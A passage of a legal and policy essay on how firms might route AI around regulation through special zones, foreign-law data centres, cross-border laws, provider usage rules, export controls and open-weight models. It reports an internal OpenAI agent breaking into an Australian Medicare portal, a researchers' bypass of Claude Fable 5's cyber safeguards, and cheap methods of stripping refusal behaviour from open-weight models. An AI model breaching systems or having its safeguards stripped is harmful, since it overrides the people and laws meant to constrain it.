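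Gulf states have more developed plans for data centres governed by foreign law. Under a 2018 decree in Bahrain, data that foreign customers store there is subject to the law and courts of the customer's own country. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 but had not enacted it by the end of that year. One of its models would give a foreign government its own data centre by treaty. Another would let a Saudi provider host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state.

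These plans mostly apply a customer's home law abroad, so they are a poor way to escape it. A French bank, for example, would use one to keep its records under French law. The risk would be greater if a customer could pick any state on the Saudi list, because it could then run a server in Riyadh under the mildest of those states' laws.

Since January 2026, Texas has had a state-wide "sandbox" in which a company can test an AI system for up to three years without some of the usual licences and rules. Britain's AI growth zones offer data centres faster planning decisions and access to power. Próspera promises "unparalleled operational freedom" to firms outside the regulated industries, a group that could include many AI developers.

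| Arrangement | What a firm would escape | What would still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom city | Federal approvals that Congress chose to waive, and state law if Congress or the state agreed | The Constitution, other federal law, and the laws of states where its customers live |
| Gulf data centre under foreign law | The host's claims over the stored data | The foreign state's law, and the laws protecting people whom the AI affects |
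| Texas sandbox | Rules that the state waived, for up to three years | The state's bans on certain harmful uses of AI, federal law and other states' laws |
| British AI growth zone | Planning delays and part of the wait for power | British law on how firms use AI |
| Próspera, as designed | Honduran rules on tax, labour, contracts and industry | Honduran criminal law, and the laws of countries where its customers live |

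### For and against private government

The economic case for special zones is that good institutions make places rich. Astral Codex Ten's *Prospectus On Próspera* presents the argument that Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai prospered because they had better legal systems than their neighbours. Poor countries find it hard to copy those systems because people who profit from the existing one block reform. A zone lets a government try new rules in a small area, and other places can copy what works. It also gives badly governed people somewhere to move within their own country. Próspera's chief executive says about 600 firms registered there and that it had 3,500 jobs at its peak, though these are the company's own figures.

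Advocates add that residents have consented. People who join Próspera sign an "agreement of coexistence", and the council describes itself as a trustee acting for them. *The Honduran ZEDE Law from Ideation to Action* (2022), from a journal sympathetic to such zones, presents Colindres's argument that Próspera has better democratic mechanisms than the rest of Honduras.

People cannot vote out a trustee as they can a government, even if the trustee acts for them, and a promoter that nominates the chief executive has a large say in how the trust is run. Critics cited in El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) call the town a corporate enclave with little democratic control. Its neighbours had signed no agreement, and in 2020 people in Crawfish Rock, the village next door, protested that nobody had consulted them. The investors point out that they had brought running water to the village's homes in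 2019, and say that 40% of the community now depends on the zone. This benefits the village but also makes it less free to object.

The consent argument is weakest for AI. A clinic's patients at least come to Roatán and can read the terms, but the Ohio borrower has not accepted the zone's rules or its arbitrators.

The host state's voters also lose some control. Honduras elects a president every four years, so a fifty-year guarantee covers about twelve elections. Investors reasonably reply that nobody would build a town in a country with a long record of political instability if the next government could cancel it without paying compensation. But the guarantee makes it expensive for later voters to reverse the arrangement. If a town's main business were AI, voters might have to pay billions to impose a safety rule on it.

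### Whether a zone would be enough

A principal who wanted to run AI without legal constraint would need more than a friendly zone. The principal would have to import chips, and the United States can refuse to license their export. A cluster of 10,000 advanced chips needs roughly 15 megawatts, a very large extra load for an island the size of Roatán. Its internet traffic also has to leave through a cable or satellite link that someone else operates. Frontier providers can also refuse to serve the zone.

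A small operation could run in the zone, since a few servers with an open-weight model would be enough to spread false rumours about a foreign bank or score loan applications. But it would attract less attention in an ordinary office in any permissive country than in a famous private city. The zone's main advantage is that it gives firms influence over the rules, which matters most to firms large enough to need the chips and power the zone lacks.

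The host can also withdraw its consent. In 2023, after Disney criticised a state law, Florida replaced the board of a special district that the company had effectively controlled since the 1960s. Honduras damaged Próspera without sending in the police. The investors acknowledge in their pleading that the state has not forced the zone to close, but the company blames legal uncertainty for halted projects and lost jobs. An AI business could move its model elsewhere, but it would have to find another willing government and negotiate again.

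## Laws that reach across borders

A lender that registers in Próspera or rents servers in Bahrain still has to follow the lending rules of its borrowers' home country if those rules cover lenders abroad. Such a law is extraterritorial, meaning that it applies to people or conduct outside the state that made it. Governments have written several such laws for AI, but they have found it much harder to collect fines or stop practices abroad than to write the rules.

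### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. France objected, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey. It held that a state may apply its law to conduct abroad unless international law forbids it, and it treated the deaths on the Turkish ship as if they had happened in Turkey. States later reversed this result for collisions by treaty, and that treaty rule ended Finland's prosecution of the *Eagle S* officers.

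Lawyers now usually expect a state to have some real connection to what it regulates, most often territory. A state may also regulate its own nationals wherever they are, as the United States does when it taxes its citizens abroad. Under the effects principle, it may regulate foreign conduct that does substantial harm at home. The American judge Learned Hand relied on this principle in 1945 against foreign aluminium producers that had agreed to limit their output. Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security or basic functions, such as forging its currency or passports.

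For AI, the effects principle matters most. If a lender in State B uses unchecked software to reject applicants in State A, A can regulate the lender because the harm falls in A. Nationality is a weaker ground for regulating companies, because a company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated. The protective principle could cover AI agents that attack a state's power grid or election systems from abroad.

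Several states can have a good claim to regulate the same act, and international law has no general rule for choosing among them.

### American statutes that stop at the border

Lawmakers don't always apply their laws abroad, even when they have the power to. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia claimed that a subsidiary in Florida had inflated its figures. Although part of the alleged deception took place in Florida, the Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that the main American law on securities fraud covers only trades in shares listed on American exchanges and other share trades made in the United States.

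*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) turned this presumption into a two-step test. The European Community and 26 of its member states had accused the tobacco company of taking part in a scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales. Under the test, a court first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If there is none, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct or interest that concerned Congress, and applies the statute only if the relevant conduct happened in the United States. The Court found a clear sign in parts of the racketeering statute but not in the clause that lets private parties sue for damages. The plaintiffs therefore had to show an injury in the United States, but they had already given up their claims for any such injury.

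In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Court explained what it meant by relevant conduct. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for heavy machinery, had won about $96 million from foreign distributors that sold their own products under its brand, mostly in Europe. All nine justices agreed to set the award aside but disagreed about the test. Five held that trademark law covers only the use of a mark within the United States. The other four would have asked whether the foreign sales were likely to confuse American consumers.

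The disagreement would matter for a law on AI. Suppose Congress banned lenders from "using" unreviewed software to reject applicants and didn't mention foreign lenders. Under the majority's approach, a lender could argue that it used the software in State B, where its servers were, so the law did not apply. Under the minority's approach, a court would look at the effect on applicants in Ohio. Congress can avoid the problem by adding a sentence that says the law applies abroad. It did so in 2001, when it extended the main federal hacking statute to foreign computers whose use affects American commerce.

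A law-following AI would have to presume, as American courts do, that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. If it treated every American statute as a rule for the whole world, it would refuse orders that no American court would call illegal.

### Article 2 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers put the territorial reach of the AI Act into its second article. The article covers three main groups:

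- providers, meaning those who develop an AI system or model and market it under their own name, if they put it on the EU market, wherever they are based
- deployers, meaning those who use an AI system in their work, if they are in the EU
- providers and deployers outside the EU, where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union"

The Act does not cover military and national security uses, or research and testing before a product reaches the market.

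The clause on output blocks the simplest form of routing. Suppose a bank in Milan sends its loan applications to a subsidiary in Dubai, which scores them with an AI system never sold in Europe. The bank uses the scores in Italy, so the Act covers the subsidiary. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, describe a similar case and cite preventing circumvention as the reason for the clause.

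Its limits are less clear. One recital refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, but the article omits the word. If a consultant in Toronto uses AI to write a report for a Canadian client, and the client forwards it to Paris, the consultant seems to be covered under the article but not under the recital. It can also be unclear where output is used. If a lender in Dubai with no European office rejects someone in Milan who applied online, the person affected is in the EU, but the lender could say that it used the output in Dubai.

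The EU AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative established there before they sell a high-risk system or a general-purpose model. This has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with an exception for many open-weight ones. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. A representative that has reason to think a model provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why, which a Delaware registered agent does not have to do.

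Nannini and colleagues point out that when one company builds an agent on another company's model, each company has its own set of duties. A start-up in Singapore that sells a recruitment agent in Germany therefore cannot leave compliance to its American model supplier.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and booking its European sales elsewhere would not lower that limit.

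Moving training abroad doesn't help providers much either. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and one recital extends this to training anywhere in the world, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules.

### What one American state can reach

The new American state laws differ in how clearly they set their own limits.

| Law | Whom it covers | How a firm could escape |
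|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with no clause on where they must be | Probably by ending its business in California |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Developers of frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | By keeping its models out of New York |
| California SB 947 | Employers that use software to discipline or dismiss staff, with no clause on location | By employing people elsewhere |
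| Illinois rules on AI in employment | Employers with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year | By employing nobody in Illinois |

None of these laws depends on where a company is incorporated or where its servers are. New York's reference to models "operating" in the state covers some servers, but the law would still apply to a developer that moved them to New Jersey if it offered the model in New York.

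The US Constitution also limits state laws. It gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against each other's businesses. Some courts had gone further and struck down state laws mainly because they controlled conduct in other states. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), pork producers asked the Supreme Court to confirm a rule against such laws. They were challenging a ban, passed by California voters, on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California eats about 13% of the country's pork and produces almost none of it, so farmers in other states bore nearly all the cost of changing the pens.

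The Court upheld the law. Many ordinary state laws affect business elsewhere, and this one treated Californian and outside farmers alike. But California had regulated what people sold in California. A California law telling a Nevada lender how to treat Nevada borrowers would be much easier to attack. The federal task force that President Trump ordered in December 2025 is supposed to challenge state AI laws partly on the ground that they regulate interstate commerce. After *Ross*, that argument is weaker against laws about sales or jobs within the state.

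Justice Kavanaugh worried that other states could use the same power, for example to ban the sale of fruit picked by people who are in the country illegally. The same reasoning could let states with opposite views on AI impose those views on developers as a condition of sale, and developers might then be unable to sell one model everywhere.

### When firms adopt a strict rule everywhere

A firm can't avoid a strict law by moving its servers if the law depends on where it sells, so it will usually stay in a large market. It then has to decide whether to follow that law only where required or everywhere.

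A firm will follow a rule even in places that don't require it if doing so costs less than keeping two versions of its product or process. A lender that pays $2 million a year for the human reviews State A requires, and has twice as many applicants elsewhere, would pay another $4 million to review them all. Running a second process without reviews might cost $300,000, so the lender will review only A's applicants. If A instead requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it there, the same test covers the model wherever the developer sells it. Following the rule elsewhere therefore costs almost nothing extra, while a separate model for A could cost millions.

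Rules about how a developer builds and tests a model are therefore likely to spread much further than rules about individual decisions. Most laws that reserve decisions for humans, including California's requirement that a person check a dismissal, govern individual decisions and so are unlikely to spread beyond their own jurisdictions.

The political scientist David Vogel called this kind of spread the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California had long set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling there, and then had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. Vogel concluded that trade can raise standards if the jurisdiction with the strict rule has a large enough market.

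Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended the idea in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. She argued that the EU can set rules for the world under five conditions. It needs a large market, the expertise to regulate, and the will to set strict rules. The rules must cover something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical or too expensive to treat markets separately. Most of these conditions hold for AI firms with European customers, but whether the last one holds varies from rule to rule.

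Privacy law offers evidence both for and against the idea that one jurisdiction's rules spread to others. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook had signed up most of its users outside North America through its Irish company, which would have brought them under the GDPR. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to terms with its American parent company.

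The record for AI is also mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, and the safety testing they promised covers models they sell everywhere. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. After Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. In January 2026, after users of xAI's Grok had made sexualised images of real people, the social network X stopped the Grok account from editing photos this way for any user, but it blocked the generation of similar images only in countries where they were illegal. A location check costs very little, so S is low too.

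Firms can also delay or withhold a product. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that this had happened with a minority of models in Europe. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. Once those requirements apply, its provider would have to change the agent or keep it out of Europe.

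The Brussels effect subjects people outside the EU to rules they had no vote on and cannot repeal. The EU's rules can also be adopted by other legislatures, whose voters have more say. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users, and requires some large foreign companies to name a local representative.

### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

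Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet. When police forces upload a picture of a stranger, Clearview's software finds other pictures of the same person. European regulators ruled that this breaks the GDPR, which covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it.

| Regulator | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
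| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

EU regulators' fines against Clearview come to €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that any have been collected. Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there, so the regulators have nothing to seize and no sales to block. American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible, and in October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could make it risky for Clearview's managers to travel to Europe.

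Regulators have had more success with Clearview's users. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the software. Such fines limit the product's use in Europe but do not remove Europeans' faces from Clearview's database.

In Britain the dispute was about whether the law applied at all. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the reach of British data protection law. On 7 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this, ruling that the law covered Clearview because its work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that a private company could not rely on an exemption for foreign states. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider the rest of Clearview's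 appeal. More than three years after the fine was issued, Britain had not collected any of it.

Clearview fared worse in American courts. In 2022 it settled a case under an Illinois law on biometric data by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies across the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of separate cases that gives the people whose faces Clearview collected a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million. Illinois is a much smaller market than the EU, but an American court can enforce its orders against a New York company.

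A developer could narrow this gap by having its AI follow the law of the place where affected people live. Clearview would then struggle to find a law-following agent to gather Europeans' photographs, whether or not France could collect a fine. The agent would still have to decide the question on which the two British tribunals disagreed.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents released in parliament, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to send instructions to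 the Medicare site's server through the public page, and read parts of the program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He agreed that Australia might never have found the breach without the email. OpenAI's agents had entered at least five Australian government websites, and the company had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents.

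Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether Australia could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Australia's Criminal Code covers computer offences committed entirely abroad if the result occurs in Australia, so distance was not the main obstacle. But the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorised, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant its AI agent to enter the government portal. A lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) also thought the offence fits AI agents poorly.

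Nobody had faced charges by November. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*, an AI-assisted summary of news reports. HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no Australian law, but gives no source. When reporters asked Albanese on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

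On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to report incidents quickly. It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Under that offence, prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the break-in. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government plans to legislate in 2027.

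Australia has more power over OpenAI than Europe has over Clearview. OpenAI has Australian customers. It and Anthropic also had partnerships with proposed data centres that were awaiting government clearance, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026). Kwon flew from the United States to answer the committee's questions.

*Legal Alignment* suggests that an AI should follow the rules for humans. That approach fails for California's law on dismissals, but it works well here. A human researcher who knowingly broke into the portal would probably have committed a crime, so the agent should have stopped. An AI henchman might instead have reasoned that there was no offence because no person was guilty.

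### Clashing duties and small markets

When several states regulate the same act, a company may be unable to satisfy all of them. In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on Iran and threatened foreign companies that dealt with certain Iranian businesses. An EU regulation of 1996, known as a blocking statute, forbids European companies to comply with those sanctions. Deutsche Telekom, which earned about half its revenue in the United States, ended its contracts with the German branch of the Iranian bank Melli. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on compliance applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to act. But it allowed national courts to excuse a company that would otherwise suffer disproportionate losses.

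An AI agent managing Telekom's contracts would have had to choose between breaking European law and exposing the company to American penalties. Despite the blocking statute, most large European companies, including the oil company Total, left Iran because they had far more to lose in the United States.

Other blocking statutes restrict sending evidence abroad. A French law bars people from giving certain business information to foreign courts except through official channels. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that American judges may demand the information anyway, and in 2007 France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had tried to obtain such information for an American case. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to hand data stored there to foreign courts or police without government approval. This law could prevent a foreign regulator from getting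 the logs of an AI agent running in Shanghai.

Regulating foreign companies can also lead to retaliation by their governments. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country. TimesLIVE reports that Washington called Australia's plans to make companies responsible for users' safety "censorship", and that Australia's ban on social media for under-16s has angered the Trump administration.

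Smaller states have fewer customers to offer a company that is considering leaving. Even in Canada, with 40 million people, Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram since August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law, though Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. A country with 400,000 people would also struggle to staff an office that can test a leading AI model.

Some smaller economies can reach foreign companies through connections other than sales. Kenyan courts ruled in 2023 and 2024 that content moderators in Nairobi could sue Meta there, although Meta argued that it was a foreign company outside their jurisdiction. A law-following AI could help states that have neither enough customers nor enough workers to exert this kind of influence. If it followed the law of the people it affected, Fiji's law would bind it as much as Germany's, without Fiji having to threaten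 penalties. But a developer would first have to choose that rule and give its agents reliable access to Fijian law, and Fiji has little power to make it do either.

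## Dependence on a few AI providers

A lender can register in Nevada, run its software in Bahrain and still buy its AI from the same San Francisco company. The provider's usage rules still apply to the lender, and so does any order the US government gives the provider. If the best models come from a few firms in one or two countries, moving to another jurisdiction may achieve much less than the principal hoped.

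### How concentrated the supply is

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make most of the leading models. Meta and xAI, also American, compete with them, and Chinese developers are some months behind.

A few companies also own most of the chips that run these models. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. According to a later Epoch AI analysis, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips and rent almost all their computing power from companies like these. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad.

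| What AI needs | Main suppliers | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025 |
| Cloud services of all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 61% of spending in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced AI chips | TSMC, in Taiwan | Nearly all |
| Machines that print the finest circuits on chips | ASML, in the Netherlands | All |

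The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Model developers have begun to sell cloud services too. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had 3% of that market and Anthropic 2%, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

American companies also supply some of the machines and design software that chip factories need. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) concluded that China could not make advanced chips without technology from a small group of democratic countries. Chinese factories have improved since then, but they still lack ASML's most advanced machines.

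Computing power is less of a bottleneck than access to models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A principal who has a model can usually find somewhere to run it.

### The provider as a border

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers in every country to automate high-stakes decisions about credit, employment or housing without human review. A lender that moved to State B to escape State A's review rule would still have to provide human review if it kept using OpenAI's models. The same policy would protect the warehouse worker in Reno whom California's law on dismissals probably does not cover.

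A usage policy is still a contract between two companies. The worker in Reno cannot enforce it, and OpenAI can rarely see whether a human has checked a list of names. Its main sanction is to close the customer's account. It can also rewrite the policy at any time.

Providers also decide which countries to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, which leave out China and Russia. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software connections from countries not on its list. A Chinese firm could get around such a list by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, so in September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported country, wherever the customer operates. The US government took a similar step for rented chips fourteen months later.

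Checking customers' identities has proved harder than writing the rule. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use certain models. *BIS Export Settlements Hit a Weekly Cadence, From Lambda Research to Plexon*, published by the compliance news aggregator Compliance Hub Wiki, reports that Anthropic told the US Senate that people linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. If that is right, Anthropic's ownership rule stopped honest subsidiaries but did much less to stop determined ones.

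### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners received it. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

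Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had not ordered a worldwide shutdown. It let a set of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable returned the next day.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested on the same tasks could write the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

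Anthropic had an interest in showing that the flaw was minor. An administration official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

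Commerce sent one company a private letter saying that it now needed a licence, a requirement that took effect without public consultation. The department relied partly on the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this rule covers a chatbot. Users see the model's answers but not its parameters or code, and the department's export bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers, but the rules do not treat a merely possible transfer as a release. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

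A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. For a principal, how quickly such an order takes effect may matter more than whether it is legal. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and complied at once, while a lawsuit would have taken months.

The government has since also got a company to limit access to a model without a formal order. At its request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

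### Whether a frontier company could leave the United States

If OpenAI or Anthropic could move abroad, the US government would lose much of this power. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the president could easily stop them. A company could still move from California to Texas, as OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed, but it would remain subject to the same federal power.

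The argument has five steps:

1. To escape the US government, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and model parameters. If it kept using American cloud companies, the government could still reach it through them.
2. The president can block the chips. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them.
3. The president can block the money and other assets. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets him freeze transactions that involve foreigners, once he has declared a threat from abroad.
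4. The company could not stay competitive without these assets.
5. The government would want to stop it. Redwood compares such a move to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing that it was moving to Canada.

Neither power needs a new act of Congress, and breaking either set of rules is a crime. Redwood therefore thinks stopping a company from leaving would be easier than nationalising it.

Redwood's argument is strongest on chips. A company that left the United States would also need new chips every year or two, and the foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to chips made abroad with American technology (Cremean 2026). TSMC would risk losing access to American equipment if it supplied a company that the United States had cut off.

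A gradual move abroad is harder to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing power, so they could rent a little more of it abroad each year without any single contract looking like an attempt to escape US law. President Biden's rule that companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States would have prevented this, but the Trump administration withdrew it. Redwood expects a backlash against gradual moves too, and thinks a company would still find it very hard to cut its ties with banks, cloud providers and other institutions subject to US law. But Redwood found no good estimates of where frontier companies' computing power is, so outsiders don't know how far such a move has already gone.

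Courts might narrow the emergency powers. IEEPA requires a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, and an American company's decision to leave starts inside it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas freezing a transaction is an outright restriction. This seems right, since the act expressly allows the president to block transactions. Model parameters are a harder case because the act exempts "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the company challenging the Fable order argued that the models fall under that exemption.

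The export rules might cover the parameters instead. According to the Harvard essay, giving them to a foreigner is probably a release of technology, though the rule that would have put them on the control list was withdrawn in May 2025. Chris McGuire pointed out on ChinaTalk that the Trump administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models when it imposed new ones on Anthropic. Commerce could fill the gap with another private letter, and a company that copied its parameters abroad after receiving the letter would probably be committing a crime.

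Staff can move abroad more freely than a developer's other assets. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral, France's leading model developer, in 2023, and no export rule stops an engineer from resigning and moving to Paris. Redwood doubts that departing staff could compete with their former companies using only what they remember. Mistral has not caught up with the American leaders, which supports that view, but a larger group with more money might do better.

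The evidence on political will is mixed. Both the Biden and Trump administrations called American leadership in AI a matter of national security, and Commerce acted within three days of Fable's release. But the government has also tried to push away a frontier company, Anthropic, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the defence secretary labelled the company a "supply chain risk", as CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* recounts. A federal judge blocked those measures. Even so, cutting off a company's government contracts is very different from letting it take its models to another country.

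A sudden departure therefore looks close to impossible, while a slow one, over many years and to a friendly country, looks difficult but possible. The president can raise the cost of moving (M) above any saving on compliance, so American lawmakers have little reason to fear that a strict federal law would drive the leading developers abroad. If Congress required AI agents to follow the law, for example, OpenAI could not realistically escape the duty by reincorporating in Dubai. But Congress has passed no such law, and keeping the companies in the country does not make it more likely to pass one.

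### Models that anyone can copy

Principals can avoid depending on the providers mainly by using open-weight models. A principal who downloads one needs no account, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, this lag is also a rough measure of how long a provider's refusal can keep principals from getting a capability.

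The lag varies by task. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, so the Fable order restricted a capability that anyone could already get elsewhere. The lag matters more on the hardest tasks, but a lender that wants software to score loan applications doesn't need the best model.

Small models run on ordinary computers. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a good laptop. The programmer Willison (2026) described running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes at the same precision. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, costs several hundred thousand dollars and rents for some tens of dollars an hour. Any medium-sized firm could afford that, though it would need many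 more servers to handle thousands of requests at once.

A law-following disposition would probably not survive in an open-weight model whose owner wanted to remove it. Researchers have already removed similar dispositions cheaply:

- Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters in 2023, using one chip and less than $200. The result refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.
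- Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in 13 open-weight models depended largely on a single direction in the models' internal activity. Erasing that direction stopped most refusals, and the models' other abilities barely suffered.
- In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship had led it to avoid. The company reported that the model reasoned as well as before.

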